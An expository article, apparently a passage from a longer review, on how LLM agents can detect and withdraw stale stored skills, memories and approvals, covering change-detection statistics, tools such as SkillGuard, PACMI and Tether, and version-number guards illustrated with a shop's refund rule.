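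False alarms still add up in a large library. At a threshold of 5, an agent with 500 skills that uses each one ten times a day would get three or four false alarms a day. The calculation also assumes that results are independent, but real failures often cluster, for instance when a supplier's website is down for an hour. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a family of detectors with formal limits on false alarms went off in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, and the harm came from the system's automatic response to alarms.

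### Why counting votes isn't enough

Some agents already keep a score for each stored lesson, but a failure lowers the score only as much as a success raises it. In ExpeL, a new lesson starts with 2 points, gains one for each vote in its favor, loses one for each vote against, and is deleted at zero. Suppose a lesson has succeeded in 95% of 200 uses and so has 182 points. If it then starts to fail 30% of the time, it still gains 0.4 points per use on average, and after another 100 uses it has about 222. The system will almost certainly never delete it.

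Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Many Steps into One* that simple vote counters of this kind are change detectors with the wrong settings. Giving successes and failures equal weight is right only if a stale decision fails as often as a good one succeeds. The right weights depend on how often good and stale decisions each fail. In the example above, one failure should cancel about six successes.

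Zhou and colleagues tested this with five openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions that took two to four steps of reasoning over a database, and stored the results as one-step shortcuts. The researchers occasionally edited the database, which made some shortcuts stale, and checked a random 10% of uses against the correct answer. In a version of the system that relied on detection alone to retire shortcuts, 156 went stale across the five models. Counters modeled on ExpeL and a similar system, ACE, left about half of these in use at the end of the test, while CUSUM with weights fitted to each shortcut left 2%. The counters took about 4,000 uses on average to retire a stale shortcut, compared with 67 for CUSUM.

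CUSUM was also useful as a backup in a system that retired shortcuts when an edit was announced. With half of the edits announced, the system gave 325 stale answers per 10,000 questions when it relied on announcements alone. Adding the full method, which included CUSUM and a test that each shortcut had to pass before use, cut this to 28.

A developer who compares methods only by average accuracy may choose one that gives more stale answers. On a history of real edits to Wikidata, a public database, where most changes were small, the counters were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the cautious method but gave three times as many stale answers. They were more accurate because they used shortcuts more often and most shortcuts were still right.

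If a system checks only 10% of uses, the 15 uses in the worked example become 150, and the plan fails about 45 times before the alarm. Rarely used decisions take even longer to check. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, accepting a rule that is right 95% of the time takes about 15 checked uses if the chance of accepting one that is right only 70% of the time must stay below 5%. At one check in ten, a rule the shop uses 1,000 times a month would pass in under a week, but one it uses twice a month would take more than six years, and the policy could easily change before then.

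### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM works best when the developer can guess the failure rate after the change. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, doesn't need this guess. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at different points, and compares the failure rates of the older and newer parts. If the rates differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older results. The window therefore grows while nothing changes, which makes the estimate more precise, and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a change. But a slow change may never make the two parts differ enough for ADWIN to detect it.

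Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate the probability that a change has happened instead of raising a yes-or-no alarm. Their method tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run either grows by one or returns to zero, and a hazard function sets the probability of a return to zero before the new result is taken into account. The method then raises the probability of the run lengths that made the result likely and lowers the others. In the locked chest example, each failure of the key made it more likely that the lock had changed, and this method extends that calculation to changes that can come at any time. Adams and MacKay tried it on measurements from a well, stock returns and dates of mining disasters. A shop that reviews its refund policy every year could set the hazard to rise as the review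 approaches, and use the resulting probability in the rule for when deliberation is worthwhile.

Brains also have to tell bad luck from change. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguish expected uncertainty, which comes from a source known to be unreliable, from unexpected uncertainty, which comes from results that strongly violate predictions. They propose that the brain signals the first with acetylcholine and the second with norepinephrine. An agent should investigate three failures in a row from a tool that normally fails 5% of the time, since the chance of that is only about 0.01%, but not from one that normally fails 30% of the time, where the chance is 2.7%. *How uncertain are you?*, a study of people's pupils as they learned changing rewards, suggests that noise also makes real changes harder to detect. Noise slows CUSUM too, which at a threshold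 of 5 takes more than twice as long to detect a rise in failures from 30% to 55% as one from 5% to 30%.

### Do language-model agents notice by themselves?

A capable model might notice the failures itself, making a separate detector unnecessary. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked reliably at a time. The reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. Ye measured the share of each agent's calls that went to the reliable group after each change, then multiplied these shares to get the agent's score, so a perfect agent would score 1.

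| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to switch after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 did better than its first score suggests, because it often called several groups at once and still finished most tasks. With a one-sentence policy, it mostly kept to the group that worked. Two of the four models hardly improved, so a developer can't assume an instruction will be enough. These results come from only 16 runs per model with ordinary instructions and eight per model with the new ones.

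In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the computer environments in which agents worked while keeping each task solvable. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their approach. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents recognized more reliably that new factors had replaced old ones than that a familiar factor now had the opposite effect.

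An outside monitor can catch some of what the agent misses. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to signals such as an agent's output, its tool calls and their timing, using 2,823 recorded runs. Dubey aimed to detect single runs going wrong rather than stored decisions going stale, but the results show which kinds of failure such signals can reveal. The main monitor caught 48 to 100% of runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of those in which it received the wrong document. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, so a developer who changes models would have to calibrate it again.

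### What outcomes can't reveal

All these methods rely on counting failures. The stale refund rule doesn't produce any, so every unauthorized refund lowers the CUSUM score. Dubey found that a wrong but plausible value can't be detected from an agent's signals without some outside reference. In those tests, simple checks together caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. One check recalculated totals from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. The shop could make opening the current policy a required call, though this would give up some of the savings from storing the rule.

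If a model judges whether each use succeeded, the judge can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem. In its tests, a common method, a rolling comparison of recent scores with earlier ones, gave false alarms in 75% of streams with no change on one dataset and 67% on another. A method designed for continuous checking gave false alarms in 3% and still detected most real changes.

Even a clear error signal may come too late. If each mistake costs $20,000, waiting for four or five before raising an alarm costs $80,000 to $100,000. The developer could set the alarm to go off at the first failure. With a normal failure rate of 5%, that would mean a false alarm every 20 uses on average, which is acceptable if a recheck costs 50 cents. But the first failure would still cost $20,000, and if it wiped a customer's only database, the alarm would not bring the data back. Decisions with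 such high stakes need a check before the agent acts.

An agent also sees outcomes only for the actions it takes. Suppose the shop's agent sends every large refund to staff because the automatic fraud check used to be unreliable. If the check improves, the agent won't find out, because it no longer runs the check. In Ye's experiment, agents did worse when the newly reliable tools had never worked before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 74% of tasks when the first group of tools became reliable again, but only 39% when the third group became reliable for the first time. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 100% and 87%.

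An alarm doesn't identify its cause. An agent may have used a skill, three retrieved notes and a habit from its training on the same task, and any of them could be stale. The direct way to find out is to rerun the task with one item removed at a time. *DriftGuard* (2026), which looks for misleading or planted memories, finds this impractical while an agent is serving users, so it does the reruns in advance and uses the results to build a faster detector. An alarm can also mean that other stored decisions are stale, including some the agent hasn't used since the change. Whatever the cause, the old failure rate may no longer be a valid baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system may have to suspend its earlier guarantees after an alarm and rebuild them from new data.

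### Rechecking without waiting for a failure

A system can also recheck its stored decisions on a schedule, even when nothing seems wrong. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a similar plan for factories, devised by H. F. Dodge. An inspector examines every item until a set number in a row are good, then examines only a fraction of them, and returns to examining every item after finding a defect. An agent could check its uses of a new skill in the same stages.

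Retraining on a schedule can work surprisingly well compared with retraining when a detector signals a change. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared ways to time a limited number of retrainings of a simple classifier. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after a change in artificial data.

| When to retrain | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
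| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold used up much of its allowance on noise before anything had changed, while ADWIN often missed gradual changes. The schedule's lower score on alternating changes could be due to chance. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) reports similar results for computer workload forecasts: ADWIN never triggered in four tests, and updating every eight steps was almost as accurate as using a purpose-built detector. These results come from small prediction models with quick feedback, so they may not carry over to agents. But a schedule needs no failure signal, which is a decisive advantage for the refund rule.

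The shop gets 1,000 refund requests a month, and the stale rule gets 30% of them wrong at an average cost of $35 each. If the agent rereads the policy once a week, a change goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average and leads to about 35 wrong payments, or $1,225. If it rereads the policy daily, a change leads to about five wrong payments, or $175. At 50 cents per reading, daily checks cost about $430 more than weekly ones over 1,000 days. If the policy changes once in that time, the daily checks save $1,050, so they are worth it. Across a library of 500 skills, however, daily checks would cost $250 a day, and the shop would have to limit them to the decisions that can do the most harm.

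A scheduled reading catches only changes in the document somebody thought to reread. Occasionally reasoning afresh about a random sample of requests is a broader check because it covers the whole case. Soar's definition of a correct chunk suggests this test. Stored answers need it because, as *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) explains, the system learns whether a stored answer would have been right only when it calls the model afresh. In a related approach, Wang and colleagues' memory design picks at random among its ways of using past records 10% of the time. For payments, the agent can reason about an alternative without trying it out on a customer.

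This gives CUSUM the signal it lacked in the refund case. Suppose fresh deliberation normally disagrees with the stored rule 5% of the time, and 30% of the time after the limit falls. These are the rates in the worked example, with disagreements in place of failures, so the alarm comes after about 15 comparisons. If the agent compares one request in ten, the alarm takes about 150 requests, during which the agent makes around 40 wrong payments, totaling $1,400. The comparisons cost $50 a month. Rereading the policy daily is cheaper and detects this change faster, but it would miss a rise in fraud that never appeared in the policy. The comparison works only if the agent deliberates without the stored rule in its prompt and opens the current policy. Otherwise it may reach the old conclusion again, and CUSUM will count the agreement as evidence that nothing has changed.

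## Tracking what a stored decision depends on, and withdrawing it

When waiting for failures would do too much harm, an agent has to check a stored decision's assumptions before acting on the decision. Compiler guards and truth maintenance systems do this, but only for assumptions already recorded in a form a program can test. A skill file is mostly ordinary prose, so a developer first has to identify the assumptions it depends on.

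Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a program called SkillGuard to do this. It works in four steps:

1. Extract. Pattern-matching rules find everything in the skill that refers to the outside world, such as web addresses, version numbers and settings. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns can't pick up, such as the expected format of a reply. A typical skill yields 15 to 40 items.
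2. Filter. The model decides whether the procedure depends on each item or only mentions it. A version number in a comment can change harmlessly, but a change to the same number in an installation command may break the skill.
3. Test. SkillGuard compares the items that matter with a list of known changes. If there is no list, it uses live sources, such as public package registries and the responses of web addresses.
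4. Repair. The failed item shows a language model which line is out of date and, where known, what should replace it. The model writes two new versions of the skill, and SkillGuard keeps the first that passes a check.

To test it, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, which has 880 pairs, each made up of a skill and a possible change. A model generated 174 of the changes, and 107 are real changes from registries and release notes. The other 599 pairs are controls in which nothing important changed, although 250 of them alter a value that the skill only mentions.

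SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. Fan and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 40% for naive probes, which test every address and version number without the filter. The filter clearly helps, but the two figures probably come from different sets of cases. At a 40% rate, the probes would have raised about 240 false alarms on the controls, and most of their alarms would have been false, yet Fan and colleagues report that 60% were right.

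### What SkillGuard misses

SkillGuard detected 76% of known changes with the best of five models and 24% with the worst. The best model missed ten of the 42 changes in its detailed results. It found every changed web address and version number, but missed three of nine changes to settings and two of five changes to the structure of data. Skills often describe settings and data structures in passing or show them only in an example, so SkillGuard may never extract the assumptions about them. It also misses assumptions that appear only when a skill runs.

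A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a skill is current. Fan and colleagues also recorded which of 49 real skills were stale, then ran SkillGuard on them using live sources. It flagged 14, of which 12 were on the list, a precision of 86%. On review, the other two were also stale. But ten of the 35 skills it passed were stale, so passing the scan lowered the chance that a skill was stale only from 45% to 29%.

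Some skills contain little for a checker to extract. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that 28.9% don't state when they apply, and that few describe how to check results or recover from failure.

Knowing what has changed makes repair much easier. One round of repair succeeded for 78% of skills when the model received the failed item, and for 10% when it was told only that the skill was stale. The success rate was 60% with a plain description of the change and 80% with three rounds of self-correction. Neither differs reliably from SkillGuard's 78%, so the benefit seems to come from knowing what changed, in whatever form. The 78% covers only changes that SkillGuard had already detected. Of all 42 changes, it detected and repaired 25 (60%).

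A repair passes the check if the skill's text contains the new value and no longer contains the old one. A program can test this without running the skill or relying on a model to judge its own work. But passing doesn't show that the repaired skill works. In the shop's case, a repair would pass if it replaced $50 with $20 but also told the agent to approve refunds above the limit instead of below it. The check can also reject a good repair that words the new requirement differently. SkillGuard repaired none of the three skills whose login method had changed, probably because a new login method requires rewriting several steps rather than replacing one value.

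### Withdrawing whatever depended on a fact

A change can also undermine decisions that don't mention what changed. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores an agent's memories as a network, with links recording which memories support others and which decisions used them. When new information arrives, a language model identifies the memories it directly replaces, and the system marks these as superseded. It then follows the links. A claim that rested on a superseded memory now needs verification, and a decision that used the claim is kept only as a historical record. The system deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. A rival method that rewrote memories in place got 58 of 100 such questions wrong.

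On 300 questions about 100 cases, PACMI made three errors and the best rival made 29. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, errors on 100 such questions rose from three to 50. When PACMI didn't follow the links, total errors rose only from three to 11, which could be chance ($p = 0.057$). Each case had six old memories, so the model answering the question could usually see the new fact anyway. The researchers also supplied the links, whereas a real agent would have to work them out.

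CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built for their *STALE* benchmark, looks for affected memories without ready-made links. It sorts memories into categories, such as health and travel, and when new information arrives, it searches the categories that the information might affect. News of a broken leg, for example, leads it to the memory of the cycling commute. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. When the agent later answers a question, it can treat only the active memories as current.

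CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall. It rejected 76.5% of false premises, far more than any model tested without it, but handled only 37.5% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marking an old fact as stale therefore isn't enough to make an agent act on the new one in ordinary requests, which are the closest to its daily work.

#### A stored "this passed"

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with PACMI, tests something closer to a safety decision. An agent publishes software and other items only if they pass verification, and it remembers earlier results to avoid repeating the checks. In one example, a software library passes because the AI model it uses passes, and the model passes because the key that signed it is valid. Many conversations later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. Nobody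 mentions the library, and the agent's memory still lists it as passed.

With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that were failing because of something they depended on. The researchers' system, Tether, stores with each result the exact versions it depended on. When the agent retrieves a result, Tether searches the whole memory for a failure anywhere along that chain. If it finds one, it shows the result as unsettled, and the agent checks again. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of these failing items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Withdrawing every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

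These figures come from conversations in which the user stated what an item depended on while asking the agent to verify it. The agent published 9.4% of such failing items when the user stated the dependency in an earlier conversation, and 22.1% when the user stated it in a later one. A weaker model, which often failed to record dependencies or failures, published 30% even when the user stated the dependency along with the verification request.

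### Gates inside a procedure, and upkeep of a library

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) puts the checks inside the procedure. Each step contains its aim, written instructions and sometimes code. Gates before and after each step test things a program can observe, such as the state of a web page. If the code no longer passes the gates, the agent falls back on the written instructions, and if those fail too, on the aim alone. The system turns a step into code only after enough successful runs, and turns it back into prose if it keeps needing repair.

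The most relevant test used GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agents learned 180 tasks on version 15, then applied what they had stored to version 18.

| Method | Tasks completed on version 18, starting fresh | Using what it stored on version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |

The old procedures neither helped nor hurt SKILL.nb in terms of tasks completed. In a separate test on 258 hard tasks, removing the gates raised the share of updates that broke something from 3.3% to 18.6% and lowered the success rate from 38.4% to 32.6%.

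El Hattami and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on reliable gates. Gates that check only the page would not detect a new refund limit, and the gate after a step runs too late to stop a payment made in that step.

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) maintains a whole library of skills between tasks. It gives each skill a contract that lists when to use it, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. It then scores each skill on how often it succeeds, how often it fails, whether it duplicates another, whether it fits the skills it works with, and whether it has a check on its results. When the library's health changes enough, SkillOps merges duplicates, repairs failing skills, retires little-used ones and adds missing checks.

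On simulated household chores, the full system succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the best rival. However, the full system includes its own planner. When Song and colleagues gave seven other agents only the maintained library, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had also deliberately damaged most of the skills in the larger test libraries, and this damage may be easier to detect than natural decay.

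### When should an agent check?

The methods disagree about this, and each choice leaves a different gap.

| Method | When it checks | What it could miss at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| PACMI, CUPMEM | When new information arrives | A policy change that nobody tells the agent about |
| SkillGuard | Whenever the developer runs a scan | A change since the last scan |
| SkillOps | Between tasks, when the library's health changes | A stale rule that never fails |
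| SKILL.nb | Before and after each step | A change that doesn't show on the page |
| Tether | When the agent retrieves a result | A dependency that nobody recorded |

An agent that checks its memory when new information arrives can revise it once and then use it many times. GitHub (2026) considered tidying up stored memories in the background for its coding assistant, Copilot, but decided that this would be expensive and would still leave conflicts to resolve at the time of use. Copilot instead stores each memory with references to the lines of code that support it, and checks those lines before using the memory. As a backstop, GitHub deletes every memory after 28 days.

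Tether's results support having the agent record a decision's dependencies when it makes the decision and check for failures when it uses it. When the researchers stored the withdrawals in memory instead of working them out each time, unsafe publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that wrote later memories had begun leaving more failed items marked as passing.

Checks at the time of use can also work on a large scale. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes one at Wix, a website hosting company. Before the model chooses a skill, a program removes the skills that the customer's account can't currently use. It removed 59.4% of about 1.75 million possible matches between a skill and a message. When the researchers replayed 1,000 higher-risk conversations without this filter, the model chose a skill the filter would have removed in 7.8% of them.

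Even a check at the time of use can come too early if the agent then waits. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, simulated five automated systems, such as a network of sensors, and compared the correct verdict on each action with the correct verdict eight steps later. It had changed in 5.3 to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. They then estimated how long each approval would stay valid:

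$$\text{steps an approval stays valid} \approx \frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{recent change per step}}$$

If a network may lose at most 10% of its data, is losing 6%, and its loss rate has been changing by one point per step, an approval should last about four steps. Rejecting approvals that were likely to expire reduced the share of approvals that were wrong by the time they were used from 3.4–24.7% to at most 1.8%. The estimate works for quantities that change gradually. A refund limit can drop from $50 to $20 overnight, so the shop has to check it immediately before each payment.

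A withdrawn decision also has to be hidden from the agent. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memories included facts already marked as withdrawn. The agents took unsafe actions in 43.1% of cases. Telling them in the prompt to disregard outdated facts only reduced this to 37.2%, because nothing showed the model which facts were outdated. When the memory system filtered out the withdrawn facts before the model saw them, the agents took no unsafe actions in 1,620 cases.

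### A version number for the refund rule

The shop could protect its refund rule by storing the policy's version number with it. Suppose the agent made the rule under version 7. Before each refund, the payment tool looks up the current version and applies the rule only if it is still 7. If the policy is now at version 8, the agent reads the new policy, reasons through the request and stores a new rule marked 8. The tool should also block the rule when it can't find the current version. Otherwise, a brief fault in the policy system could let an outdated rule through.

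Any edit to the policy triggers this guard, even a minor one, but a needless refusal adds only one round of reasoning, which costs 50 cents in the earlier example. If a lookup costs one cent, checking 1,000 requests a month costs $10. Rereading the policy daily costs about $15 a month and still allows about five wrong payments after each change.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a program that passed its original tests despite a bug. It stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking one request updated the shared number, so a stale decision about another request looked current. To avoid this, the shop should store a separate version number with each rule.

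The payment tool should enforce the check, because an agent might ignore an instruction in its prompt. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a system that looked up the current permission before every sensitive operation blocked all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission, while a system that relied on the original approval blocked none. With the live checks, work still succeeded in all 16 cases where permission remained valid. The researchers scripted these operations, so the test shows that the block works but not how often an agent would need it.

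The version number also has to cover everything the rule triggers. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of a support workflow that issues refunds and keeps the same name after an update makes it also export data. The refund policy's version wouldn't change, so the shop would need a second version number for the workflow. Real products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about approvals that allowed more than they should have. In five, the approval remained in effect after something it depended on, such as a script or a setting, had changed.

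### A stored judgment that an action is harmless

The version number works because somebody wrote the refund policy down and keeps it up to date, but many safety judgments aren't based on a document like that.

Suppose the support agent once concluded that sending a customer's order history to the email address on the account is harmless, and now does so whenever somebody asks. That conclusion depends on the customer controlling the mailbox, nobody else reading it, and the history containing nothing dangerous. Then a customer leaves a violent partner who still knows the mailbox password, and the latest order shows the customer's new address. Every guard still passes, because the email tool works as before, the account page looks the same, and the privacy policy has the same version number.

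Assumptions about permissions are the easiest to check, because some system usually holds the current answer. Assumptions about people are harder. A system like CUPMEM might connect the customer's separation with the mailbox, but only if the customer mentions it. Assumptions about consequences, such as whether an order history could hurt somebody, are predictions, so no system holds the answer.

The agent could write down its assumptions when it makes the judgment, while the reasoning is still in its prompt. An incomplete list protected far less than a complete one in Tether's results. In the tests that separated dependencies from results, the agent published one of 370 failing items when the recorded chain was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The user had explicitly stated all of those links, but an agent that judges an email harmless may never state its assumption that nobody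 else reads the mailbox. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) similarly argues that stored permissions keep only part of the information that justified them.

Guarding some of the assumptions still helps. Suppose a judgment rests on five assumptions, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. With no guards, the chance that at least one has failed unnoticed after a year is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45%. Reliable guards on three of them reduce it to $1 - 0.99^{24}$, or about 21%. A 21% risk may be acceptable for a small refund but not for an action that could endanger someone.

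None of the main methods appears to have been tested on a judgment of this kind. SkillGuard's tests concern software, addresses and settings, and Fan and colleagues warn that it can miss assumptions that are implicit or can't be checked against a public source. PACMI and CUPMEM answer questions about stored facts, such as where a user lives. The tests of SKILL.nb and SkillOps measure whether an agent completes its task. Tether comes closest, but its agent can always call a tool that gives the correct verdict, whereas no tool can show the shop's agent for certain whether an email will put a customer at risk.

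One option is to treat such a judgment as unproven instead of valid. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, marks a stored result as unprovable if the evidence behind it has changed and the system can't get the new version. The shop could apply the same label to any judgment whose assumptions it can't check, and have the agent reason through the case again or ask a person each time. New reasoning wouldn't reveal the violent partner either, but it might lead the agent to ask the customer whether the address is still private before sending anything.

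The shop could test this by giving several agents the same stored judgment, with the relevant assumption recorded for only half of them. It would then change one fact: who may see the order history, who reads the mailbox, or what the history reveals. The shop would count how often each group reconsidered the judgment before sending the email, and how often each did so when only something irrelevant had changed.
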